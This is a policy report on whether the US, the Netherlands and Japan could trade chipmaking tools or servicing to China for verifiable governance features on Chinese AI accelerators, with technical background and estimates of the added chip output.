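# Offering China chipmaking tools and servicing in return for governance features on its AI chips

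## How chipmaking tools, export controls and chip governance features fit together

AI accelerators are chips, or packages of chips, built for training and running AI models. China designs its own, the best known being Huawei's Ascend, and makes them in factories (fabs) that run largely on foreign machines, above all lithography scanners from the Dutch company ASML. The Netherlands has barred the most advanced scanners from China since 2019 and, like the United States and Japan, restricts a range of less advanced tools (Fedasiuk and Torres, *The Lithography Loophole*, 2026). The MATCH Act, a US bill, would go further by targeting the sale and servicing of an older class of scanner that China still buys (Ma, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, 2026). The bill could pass in December 2026, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions*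 (2026).

These controls also give the governments that impose them something to trade. They could supply some tools, or let ASML and others keep repairing the machines China already has, in return for governance features on Chinese AI accelerators, which are functions built into a chip that let others verify or limit its location or use. Whether this trade is sensible depends a good deal on what each machine does in a fab.

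### How a fab makes a logic chip

Logic chips, which calculate rather than store data, are made on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The fab builds the circuits in layers. For a typical layer, a deposition tool first covers the wafer with a thin film of metal or insulator. Another machine coats the film with light-sensitive resist, and a lithography scanner projects a shrunken image of the circuit pattern onto the resist. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etch tool removes the film where the resist is gone. Inspection tools then measure the lines and look for defects before the fab starts the next layer.

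A modern 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to Fedasiuk and Torres, so small faults add up. If each step spoiled 1 per cent of the chips on a wafer, fewer than half would survive 80 steps.

The Dutch company ASML accounts for about 90 per cent of shipments of the scanners that matter most to China. American companies are the only or dominant suppliers of tools for deposition, etching and process control (measuring and inspection), according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, and nearly every Chinese fab depends on American equipment.

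The scanner sets how fine the pattern can be, and the wavelength of its light sets the scanner's limit. Light spreads out as it passes through a fine pattern, and the finer the pattern, the wider the spread. Once the spread is too wide for the lens to gather, the lines blur together. Engineers write the limit as

R = k₁ × λ / NA

Here R is the half-pitch, which is half the distance at which a set of parallel lines repeats, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. The factor k₁ accounts for everything else in the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure of dense lines.

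The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193-nanometre light. With air between the lens and the wafer, the numerical aperture (NA) reaches about 0.93 and the smallest half-pitch is 52 nanometres. A DUV immersion scanner fills that gap with purified water. Steeply angled light that would reflect back into the lens at an air gap can pass into water, which raises the NA to about 1.35 and reduces the smallest half-pitch to 36 nanometres. Immersion scanners are the most advanced type China has been able to buy.

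An EUV scanner uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with a much smaller aperture (0.33 in the standard model), the same formula gives a half-pitch of about 10 nanometres. The engineering is far harder because almost every material, including glass, absorbs light at this wavelength, so the machine has to steer the light with mirrors. It makes the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser. ASML is the only maker, and Fedasiuk and Torres put the price at $150 million to $400 million per machine.

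China has no EUV scanners from ASML, yet SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker that supplies Huawei, was selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022. "7-nanometre" is the name of a generation, not a measurement of anything on the chip. The tightest metal lines repeat about every 40 nanometres, a half-pitch of 20, which is too fine for one immersion exposure to print. The fab instead uses two exposures, a technique called multi-patterning. It prints lines 80 nanometres apart, shifts the pattern by 40 nanometres, and prints a second set in the gaps.

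Another version of multi-patterning forms part of the pattern without the scanner. The fab prints a line, deposits a film on both of its sides, then etches the line away, leaving two thin walls in its place. Etch and deposition tools can therefore partly make up for a scanner's limits, and a fab that relies on multi-patterning needs more of these tools.

The method is expensive. Each exposure has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and every extra step adds another chance of a defect. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese fabs spend one and a half to two times as many hours per wafer on immersion scanners as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC spends on EUV scanners. They also cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent, with as few as 20 per cent of the chips usable. These are outsiders' figures and could be quite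 inaccurate, but they suggest that an offer could be worth something to China without including EUV scanners. More immersion scanners, better etch tools or servicing for existing machines would all help. Each scanner needs specialist maintenance about every six months.

### What a governance feature does

Chip designers already build security functions into their products for commercial reasons. For example, a bank that rents an AI chip in someone else's data centre wants proof that nobody has tampered with the chip. Governance features use the same kind of function to serve an outside party, such as a foreign government or an international inspectorate.

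Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, state or workload. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the silicon. At start-up, the chip checks that its firmware carries the right signature, then signs a short report with the key. An outsider with the matching public key can confirm which chip produced the report and that nobody has altered it. An inspector could use this to confirm that an accelerator in a Chinese data centre is running the agreed firmware, without seeing the customer's model or data. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already offers attestation to cloud customers (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), but a commercial product does not have to withstand a government that owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory. Ansari rates attestation that could withstand this as still needing research and development.

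Location verification shows roughly where a chip is. In the best-developed version, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometres of the server. If accelerators registered to a data centre in Shanghai began to take 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Shanghai, the delay would be a reason to check whether they had been moved. The method cannot distinguish between two buildings in the same city, which matters more for chips inside China than for the smuggling cases that most of its designers have in mind.

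Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think this timing method could be working in about a year. They class it as novel because nobody yet uses it to check export controls, and note that it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Ansari agrees that a software version is close but thinks a tamper-resistant hardware version needs more research.

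The American chip industry's trade association called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Nvidia, a member, privately told Congressman Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The report of Nvidia's statement rests on Foster's account, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. Still, the statement fits what the researchers found about whether tracking is technically feasible.

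An operating licence is a signed certificate that lets a chip run for a fixed period, say three months. If the issuer does not send a new certificate before the old one expires, the chip slows down or stops. If a thousand accelerators went missing from a declared data centre, the issuer could decline to renew their licences. One design that Ansari reviews would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel already sells a product that unlocks processor features in a broadly similar way, but Ansari considers a version fit to enforce an agreement between states to be at the research stage.

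Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the more demanding on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. On those figures, if development started in January 2027, the mechanisms would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that, with lead times like these, research cannot wait until a policy requires it.

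A more ambitious design could combine all three functions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor", sealed with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which would verify claims about the chip's use and, if the parties wished, enforce rules on it. The paper concedes that early versions may have to compromise on security. Ansari thinks that perfect security is the wrong target, and would hold chips to the same standard as the seals nuclear inspectors use, which can be breakable as long as they show when somebody has broken them.

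### Why American rules stop short of Chinese-made chips

Most of the practical work on these features concerns American chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress may fold into the same defence legislation as the MATCH Act, would require a security mechanism on covered AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's text, under which the duty applies when somebody exports or re-exports a chip, or transfers it to or within a foreign country. The aim is to catch diversion to places such as China. When Huawei designs an Ascend accelerator, SMIC makes it and a Chinese data centre installs it, there is no American exporter on whom Washington could place the duty.

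There is also a technical reason. The secret key goes into the silicon at the factory, and the circuits that enforce a licence are part of the chip's design, so an outside government cannot add either afterwards.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members would sell the best AI chips only to states that met agreed safeguards. The members could insist on governance features because all the latest chips came from their own fabs. That reasoning does not apply to chips from SMIC. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, accept that a state able to make its own chips could go back to making them without the features, even after signing an agreement.

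They add that such an exit would be gradual, giving others time to react, and raise the possibility of deliberately spreading the supply chain so that no state or bloc can produce chips alone. China's reliance on foreign chipmaking tools already partly creates that arrangement, though nobody planned it. This reliance is the main reason to think that offering tools could persuade China to put governance features on its own AI chips, which American chip rules cannot cover.

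### The exchange, and who has come close to proposing it

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan would let China have DUV immersion scanners, etch and deposition tools, or servicing for its installed base, meaning the foreign machines already working in its fabs. In return, China would require governance features on the AI accelerators that its companies design and make, and would let outsiders check that the features were present and working. Beijing would hope to get more and cheaper accelerators, and a supply of spare parts that did not depend on what the US Congress passed next. The other governments would hope to learn where Chinese accelerators are and some of what they run, and perhaps to gain a means of limiting them. They would also hope to have a working system of checks before a wider AI agreement needed one. However, the deal would increase China's computing power, and the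 other governments would bear the greater risk if it collapsed, because China could keep using the scanners for some time while Huawei could leave the features out of its next chip.

No government or author appears to have proposed this exact exchange. This report examines it as an option.

Among researchers, Belfield comes closest to proposing this trade. His agreement would cover both AI chips and the very advanced equipment needed to make them, and would offer China a path to looser controls if others could verify its assurances. But the features would go on chips that China bought, and he thought a monitoring agency made up of American allies, without China, was more likely. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) links tools to verification more directly, arguing that governments should, at a minimum, let chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to comply with a future verification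 regime. That could be read as a condition China could meet, but Barnett wants to keep chipmaking concentrated and supports export controls on the equipment for that reason. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) sets out an explicit bargain in which manufacturers that embed governance modules gain wider market access, but for selling chips, not the tools to make them.

Other papers treat limits on chipmaking tools and governance features on chips as separate restrictions. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists both limits on EUV scanners and mandatory governance features, but doesn't suggest trading one for the other. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Two include export controls on fab equipment, both to keep new chips under control rather than to encourage countries to join.

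US officials have traded technology controls for things other than chip governance features. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly raised the possibility of extending the model to other industries, as Fortune (2025) reported. A month earlier, Washington had lifted restrictions on chip design software, apparently as part of a trade framework with Beijing, according to The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table*. This is a closer parallel because the software, like a scanner, is a means of making chips.

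Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher* (2025) relays one analyst's view that the administration was holding back new controls on chipmaking equipment to protect the trade talks with China. China has asked for easier access to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an accelerator, according to a Financial Times report cited in Daily Sabah's *China wants US to ease AI chip-export controls for trade deal*.

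Many people in Washington think the US should not negotiate over these controls. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". His successors have negotiated over them, but they did not ask China to build anything into its own chips in any of the reported deals.

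## Choosing what to offer: scanners, etch and deposition tools, or servicing

Chinese fabs already buy a great deal of foreign equipment. In 2024 they spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. That figure comes from the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained sales data from all five. To be worth anything to Beijing, an offer would have to include something China cannot buy today, or secure a supply it might lose.

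EUV scanners, which China cannot buy, are a poor choice for this exchange. They would remove the main limit on how advanced Chinese chips can be, and the supplying governments could not get the technology back if the deal failed. The realistic options start with the DUV immersion scanner.

### Immersion scanners

The older models are ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML has retired the 1970i, so any offer would have to be of versions of the 1980i. The latest version exposes 330 wafers an hour and can print a half-pitch of 38 nanometres, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*. Chipmakers generally use it for the layers just above the transistors, which need slightly less precision than the transistors. SMIC can also use these machines for its 7-nanometre chips.

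ASML does not publish prices, but Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that China bought about 90 immersion scanners in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, or $56 million to $78 million each. In *Lithography War* (2026), the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein values China's fleet of about 350 at more than $25 billion, or a little over $70 million each. With regular servicing, a scanner could work for up to 30 years, according to CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025).

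China can still buy the 1980i. ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export it since September 2024, but this is not a ban, as Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026) points out. The tightest rules apply to a small number of advanced fabs, such as SMIC's 7-nanometre lines. Chinese orders for the model nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, and ASML expects China to make up about 20 per cent of its total sales in 2026, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). Offering older scanners would therefore let the most tightly restricted fabs buy them and give some assurance that sales to other fabs would continue.

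The Dutch government restricted exports of the newer models (the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i) to China in late 2023, and Chinese orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero. Their main advantage over the latest 1980i is overlay, which is how accurately the scanner lines up one exposure with another. They are not faster. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* gives a speed of 295 wafers an hour, and the lens has the same numerical aperture of 1.35, so a single exposure cannot print much finer lines.

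Suppose a fab uses two exposures to print lines 20 nanometres wide with 20-nanometre gaps. If the second exposure is off by 2.5 nanometres, ASML's overlay figure for the 1980Fi, one gap shrinks to 17.5 nanometres and the next widens to 22.5. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, written in early 2023, gives an overlay of 1.5 nanometres for the 2100i, which would leave the narrow gap at 18.5. Etching and deposition add further errors, and two lines that end up too close can short-circuit. The extra nanometre of accuracy therefore produces more working chips, especially at the 5-nanometre node. Offering the newer scanners would be a real concession, but they would help most with the chips that the controls are meant to limit.

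Besides ASML, Japan's Nikon is the only established maker of immersion scanners. @lithos_graphein considers Nikon's machines as good as ASML's but says Nikon cannot get them into advanced fabs.

### Etch, deposition and inspection tools

ASML accounted for nearly $12 billion of the five large toolmakers' $38 billion in sales to China in 2024, and the other four accounted for about $26 billion. Much of that $26 billion was for machines that get less attention than scanners but that an advanced fab needs in greater numbers.

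Lam, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron make both etch and deposition tools, and ASM International in the Netherlands also makes deposition tools. Multi-patterning raises the demands on both kinds of tool. When a fab forms lines by coating the sides of a temporary line, the film's thickness sets the width of the final lines, so an uneven film produces uneven lines however good the scanner is.

Huxiu lists several specialised tools among the machines that the MATCH Act would stop China buying. Cryogenic etch tools chill the wafer to cut very deep, narrow holes, mainly for flash memory. Other tools etch and fill through-silicon vias, the vertical wires that connect the stacked chips in high-bandwidth memory. Cobalt deposition tools help make the narrowest wiring. Cryogenic etch would do the least for AI accelerators directly, while the tools for through-silicon vias could do a lot, because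 every Ascend-type accelerator needs fast memory.

KLA dominates the market for inspection tools, with some competition from Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. These tools help engineers find which of several hundred manufacturing steps is spoiling the chips. They may be worth as much as another scanner to a fab that throws away most of its 5-nanometre chips.

Few prices for these machines are public. Most etch and deposition tools sell for single-digit millions of dollars each, while prices for inspection tools vary widely. All of these machines can run for decades with spare parts.

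US export controls on chipmaking tools vary by tool and customer. The House Select Committee on the CCP counts more than three dozen types of equipment that the US controls countrywide for China because only advanced chips require them. A larger group of tools, which the committee calls "node-agnostic", can be used to make chips of any generation. The US restricts these only for certain companies and fabs, so other Chinese firms can buy them without a licence.

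Dutch and Japanese companies have more freedom to sell to China than American ones do. In 2024 the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were on US restricted lists. Tokyo Electron alone sold $1.23 billion. If Washington let American companies sell to these buyers again, some of the orders would move from Tokyo Electron to Lam and Applied Materials, and China would gain less than the American sales figures would suggest. It would gain less still where Chinese companies already make good alternatives, which is more common in etch and deposition than in lithography.

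### Components

Toolmakers buy many parts from other firms. For example, Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany is ASML's only supplier of lenses. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner 2026), a version of the MATCH Act from its House sponsor, lists components that officials should consider controlling. The list includes light sources, optics, the electrostatic chucks that use electric charge to hold a wafer flat, and the radio-frequency generators that power an etch tool. The US government already controls some components, and the House committee wants it to restrict more.

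An offer could include components as spare parts for foreign machines, with the old part returned in exchange, but it should not include components for Chinese toolmakers. A new lens element for an ASML scanner keeps that scanner working, but optics of the same quality could help a Chinese toolmaker build scanners that compete with ASML's. China would then have less reason to keep its side of the bargain.

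### What servicing consists of

Baumgartner defines servicing to include repairs, installation, calibration, training, software updates and help with the fab's manufacturing process, whether on site or remote. China depends on the manufacturer much more for some of these services than for others.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to swap parts, adjust machines and fix faults. At ASML, junior engineers do "regular basic, pre-defined maintenance", while senior engineers set the approach to harder problems, according to the company's job advertisement *Field Service Engineer*. The six-monthly specialist maintenance is in addition to this daily work.

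CNAS considers ASML the only company that can do the specialist work. ChinaTalk is less sure, because most of the field engineers in China are Chinese nationals hired locally, and the fabs could offer them jobs if ASML left. ASML also sends some specialists from abroad, who would be harder to replace, but routine labour is probably its weakest source of leverage over the fabs.

**Consumables and light-source parts.** An immersion scanner gets its 193-nanometre light from an excimer laser, which sends electrical pulses through a mixture of gases. The laser uses up its gas and eventually wears out. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, and Gigaphoton in Japan make the replacements, which an ASML engineer usually fits. Etch and deposition tools also need new parts constantly.

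Many worn parts go to a repair centre, and the company later reuses them. ASML reuses 90 per cent of the parts that come back from customers and its own factory, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. It has repair centres in Beijing, elsewhere in Asia, and in Europe and the United States. The market researcher TrendForce relays a Chinese report that a new centre in Beijing will cut costs and delays. Local repairs help Chinese fabs, but governments that wanted to be able to stop the flow of parts would prefer the repairs to happen outside China.

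Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, is another regular purchase. A handful of Japanese companies make most of the world's supply. In 2023 SemiAnalysis noted that the three governments' new agreement did not restrict photoresist. Fabs cannot store it for long, so a promise to keep selling it would be easy to withdraw. But the promise would have value only if China feared losing the supply.

Scanners need recalibrating because their overlay, the accuracy with which they align each layer of a chip with the layers below, drifts as parts wear and lenses heat up. A fab can run routine checks with test wafers, but replacing a major part may mean readjusting the whole machine. TrendForce doubts that outside maintenance firms could fully reproduce the manufacturer's precision parts, software and settings.

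ASML controls the software that runs its scanners and can update it and diagnose some faults remotely. It also sells upgrades. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* states that the company can bring any NXT model up to "the latest technology". An agreement that allowed "servicing" without defining it could therefore give China some of the advantages of newer scanners even if no new scanners were exported. The negotiators would need to specify which upgrades were allowed, and it would be safest to permit only those that kept a machine at its original performance.

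**Machine data.** Scanners continuously record measurements of their own operation. @lithos_graphein, an anonymous engineer, says that even the fabs cannot see much of this data, which ASML uses to improve its designs. The engineer argues that if ASML had to stop servicing the scanners, a Chinese toolmaker could get at the data and learn how to build a competitive one. The claim deserves some caution because its source is anonymous and is arguing against a servicing ban. It still suggests that an offer should let ASML keep the data, which Chinese fabs have managed without so far.

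ASML reported that its service and upgrade business brought in €8.2 billion worldwide in 2025, a quarter of the company's sales. China's share of that revenue is not public.

China can already get most of its servicing from Dutch and Japanese companies, but since 2023 ASML has needed government approval to service or supply parts for scanners under Dutch export control (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). American companies need a licence from Washington to service equipment in China's advanced fabs. Applied Materials had to stop maintaining machines for some Chinese customers, which reduced its revenue by about $400 million in its 2025 financial year, according to TrendForce.

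An offer of servicing could therefore mean letting Applied Materials, Lam and KLA return to the advanced fabs, which would be a new benefit that China would notice quickly. It could instead mean letting ASML and Tokyo Electron stay, which would only protect what China already has. That promise would matter more if the MATCH Act passed, since the act would require licences for servicing in the fabs it covers. Freifeld reported in April 2026 that a revised version of the bill had dropped an earlier policy of refusing those licences.

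### Why "mature-node" tools are hard to confine to mature chips

Very few useful tools are limited to making ordinary chips, such as those for cars and washing machines. If more were, the other governments could offer China something of commercial value without changing its supply of AI accelerators.

An immersion scanner works on many generations of chip. A fab making 28-nanometre chips uses it for the finest layers, and a fab making 7-nanometre chips can use the same model with more exposures and tighter control. ASML's page for the 1980Fi mentions "both advanced and mature semiconductor nodes", and ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* recommends the slightly older version for high-volume production at advanced nodes. Etch and deposition tools are just as flexible, since a fab can often adapt them by changing the gases, temperature and timing.

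One risk is that a machine sold for ordinary chips ends up making advanced ones. The House Select Committee on the CCP suspects this may be happening with the 1980i but does not prove it. The committee recommends selling only to the final user, requiring toolmakers to inspect fabs routinely, and fitting appropriate tools with location tracking. These measures would make it harder to move a machine or change its use.

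They would do nothing about substitution, which I think is the more serious problem.

Suppose ASML delivers 20 scanners to a fab that makes car chips. The Chinese industry could then switch 20 of its existing scanners from ordinary chips to AI accelerators. Inspecting the new scanners would not reveal this, because they would all still be at the fab making car chips.

China already has many machines it could reassign to making AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that SMIC alone had more than 100 DUV scanners, enough to make well over 100,000 wafers a month of 7-nanometre chips if it moved them all to that work. This is a theoretical ceiling, because SMIC would also need the other tools and would have to abandon its existing customers. But reassigning even a few scanners could matter, because China makes so few accelerators.

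Fedasiuk and Torres would set the limit by measurable performance, such as overlay and lens aperture, rather than by the buyer's stated purpose. This is more robust, but the performance limit would have to be very low to exclude all advanced chips. SemiAnalysis calculated that even a scanner without immersion could print the 40-nanometre spacing of a 7-nanometre chip if the fab used multi-patterning that divides the spacing by four. The scanner would then print lines 160 nanometres apart, a half-pitch of 80, which gives k₁ = 80 × 0.93 / 193, or about 0.39. This is well above the physical limit of 0.25, though the process would cost more than with immersion.

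Anyone designing the offer should therefore count every immersion scanner as extra capacity for AI chips, whatever the contract says about its use.

### Comparing the options

The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Item | Value to an advanced fab | One-off or continuing benefit | Ease of withdrawal | Chips it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older immersion scanners (1980i) | High | One-off, lasting up to 30 years with servicing | Hard after delivery | Ordinary and AI |
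| Newer immersion scanners (2000i and later) | Very high | One-off, with a similar life | Hard after delivery | Mostly advanced, including AI |
| Cryogenic etch tools | Low for accelerators, high for flash memory | One-off | Hard after delivery | Mainly memory |
| Other etch and deposition tools | High, but less where Chinese tools are good | One-off, with a steady need for parts | Hard after delivery | Ordinary and AI |
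| Inspection tools | High where many chips fail | One-off | Hard after delivery | Ordinary and AI |
| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Indirect, but large over time | Continuing, and the knowledge stays | Supply is easy to stop, learning is not | Ordinary and AI |
| Spare parts and light sources | High | Continuing | Easy, unless China has a stockpile | Ordinary and AI |
| Engineers, calibration and software | High | Continuing | Easy for software, harder for local staff | Ordinary and AI |

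Spare parts, calibration and software are the best option for the governments making the offer, because the supply can be cut off later. But China already gets much of this from ASML and Tokyo Electron, so Beijing may not think it is worth accepting governance features on its AI chips to get more. Access to American servicing would be a stronger inducement and could still be withdrawn.

If that was not enough, the next option to consider would be a limited number of 1980i scanners for fabs that cannot easily buy them. Offering the newer scanners would give away more than offering the older ones, and they would be just as hard to recover, so they make sense only in return for much stronger governance features.

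## Estimating how many AI chips the offer would add

Ten 1980i scanners would cost China roughly $560 million to $780 million, going by Fedasiuk and Torres' estimates, and would equal about a ninth of the immersion scanners it bought in 2024. An offer of that size makes a convenient test case. Two sums give the number of accelerators the scanners could add:

wafers per year = scanners × wafers per hour × working hours ÷ immersion exposures per wafer

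accelerators per year = wafers per year × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per accelerator

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and yield is the share of dies that work. The first calculation divides by the number of exposures per wafer because scanner speed is measured in passes, and each wafer needs many passes.

### The sum for ten scanners

Fedasiuk and Torres give a speed of 275 to 330 wafers an hour for ASML's 1980 series, and a ceiling of 2.4 million passes per machine a year. The ceiling is based on running at 275 wafers an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, which leaves no time for maintenance, test wafers or waiting for other tools. Running for 60 to 80 per cent of the year is more realistic, though this range is an assumption.

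The number of immersion exposures is harder to estimate. Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps for a 7-nanometre chip, but a fab can print the coarser layers on simpler scanners. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*, from 2016, quotes an ASML figure of 34 steps with immersion and multi-patterning, compared with 9 with EUV. The 34 steps probably cover only the finest layers. The low case below uses 80 immersion steps and the high case uses 34.

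The example uses the Ascend 950, Huawei's main accelerator for 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, says in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) that each chip has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 143 complete dies of that size.

Fedasiuk and Torres cite a 20 per cent yield for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports the same figure from CSIS for 7 nanometres, so the low case uses 20 per cent. The high case assumes that SMIC reaches 50 per cent.

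| Input | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra scanners | 10 | 10 | Example |
| Wafers per hour | 275 | 330 | Fedasiuk and Torres |
| Working hours a year | 5,300 | 7,000 | Assumption |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 80 | 34 | Low: Fedasiuk and Torres, assuming every step uses immersion. High: Semiconductor Engineering |
| **Wafers a year** | **182,000** | **679,000** | Result |
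| Dies per wafer | 143 | 143 | Calculated from Epoch AI's die size |
| Yield | 20% | 50% | Low: Wccftech. High: assumption |
| Dies per accelerator | 2 | 2 | Epoch AI |
| **Accelerators a year** | **2.6 million** | **24 million** | Result |

Both results exceed the 1.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in the whole of 2026.

The low case may still be too high. If the dozen finest layers each need four exposures, and the count of 80 leaves out the repeats, the total rises to 116 exposures and the result falls to 1.8 million accelerators. SemiAnalysis' 2023 estimate for SMIC's fleet works out at roughly 1,000 wafers a month per scanner, which would give 1.7 million. Some accelerators also fail in packaging, when the dies and memory are put into one unit, and Epoch AI's figure for this loss would cut any of these results by 20 per cent. Even so, ten scanners could print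 nearly as many accelerators as Huawei makes in a year.

This is the most the scanners could print, assuming the fab had everything else it needed and used them only for AI chips. China already has about 350 immersion scanners. If ten are enough for all of Huawei's accelerators, a general shortage of scanners is unlikely to be what limits how many Huawei can make.

### Testing Fedasiuk and Torres' estimate

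Fedasiuk and Torres reach a more alarming conclusion from similar figures. They estimate that the 90 or so immersion scanners China bought in 2024 could support several million 7-nanometre wafers a year. Their arithmetic is roughly right. If each of the 90 machines makes 2.4 million passes a year and each wafer needs 80 exposures, the total is 2.7 million wafers a year, or 1.6 million with the shorter working hours of the low case.

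They consider this far more than Huawei needed for the 800,000 accelerators it reportedly shipped in 2025. They expect China's whole fleet of several hundred scanners to be able to print Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million dies. The target comes from a Bloomberg report, and IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* describes it as an upper figure for the whole Ascend line. If all the dies were the larger ones used in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, each would measure about 665 square millimetres. About 80 would fit on a wafer, and 16 of them would work at a 20 per cent yield. (CSIS' figures, as Wccftech relays them, also imply 16.) Huawei would then need 100,000 wafers, or 8 million passes, which is less than a year's work for six scanners.

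So even on cautious assumptions, the scanners that China bought in 2024 alone could print about 16 times the target. Fedasiuk and Torres treat China's large capacity as a reason to stop further sales. That capacity also implies that stopping sales would not reduce Huawei's output much for some time, and that ten more scanners would not raise it much.

The American Enterprise Institute report also lists memory and packaging as bottlenecks, but treats logic chips as the most important one. Two of the sources in its endnotes have titles that describe memory as a bottleneck.

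### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the tightest limit at present, because an accelerator's circuits stand idle if data does not reach them quickly enough.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) forecast that SMIC would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B, but that Huawei would not have enough HBM to use them all. It estimated that in 2026 Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs with enough HBM, but only 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. It noted that China had asked the US for easier access to HBM but not for lithography tools.

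Epoch AI's later estimate for Chinese HBM is similar: enough for about 240,000 accelerators in 2026. The rest of Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators use memory from other sources. About 750,000 are Ascend 950PRs, which use slower memory that Chinese companies already make in large quantities. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the American controls took effect or that smugglers brought in during 2025. The remaining 80,000 use HBM smuggled more recently. Epoch AI acknowledges that its smuggling figures are speculative, and it expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

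Recent prices also suggest that memory is limiting chip production. Huawei's 950DT has the same dies as the 950PR but faster memory. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), as HBM became more expensive. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei has not said who makes the HBM it ships.

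The 950PR shows that Huawei can get around the limit by using slower memory. The chip works best for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt. Writing the answer requires fetching the model's parameters repeatedly, and slower memory slows this down. Patel and colleagues had thought chips with slower memory unsuitable for serving leading models on a large scale, but Huawei now plans to make half its accelerators with it. Extra dies could therefore still become useful chips, though less useful than those with faster memory.

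More scanners could also help China make memory. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, uses immersion multi-patterning for its best memory. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* argues that the supply of scanners limits CXMT's growth more than factory space does. The article forecasts that CXMT will process about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026.

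But CXMT will use only about 30,000 of those wafers for HBM, according to SemiAnalysis estimates cited by Epoch AI. It could move more of its existing production to HBM without buying any scanners. To do that, it needs equipment to etch and fill the holes for the vertical wires through each memory die and to stack the dies, and it needs to get better at using that equipment. It would also have to give up sales of ordinary memory while prices are very high.

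An offer that left out scanners but included tools for these vertical wires could therefore add more accelerators than ten scanners would. If China had produced twice as much HBM in 2026, Huawei could have made roughly 240,000 more accelerators. Not all of such an increase would be due to American tools, because Patel and colleagues found that CXMT could still buy good equipment for the job from Japan.

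### Yield and other tools

Improving yield increases chip output without requiring more scanners. In the low case, raising yield from 20 to 40 per cent would double the number of accelerators SMIC can make with each scanner it already uses for them.

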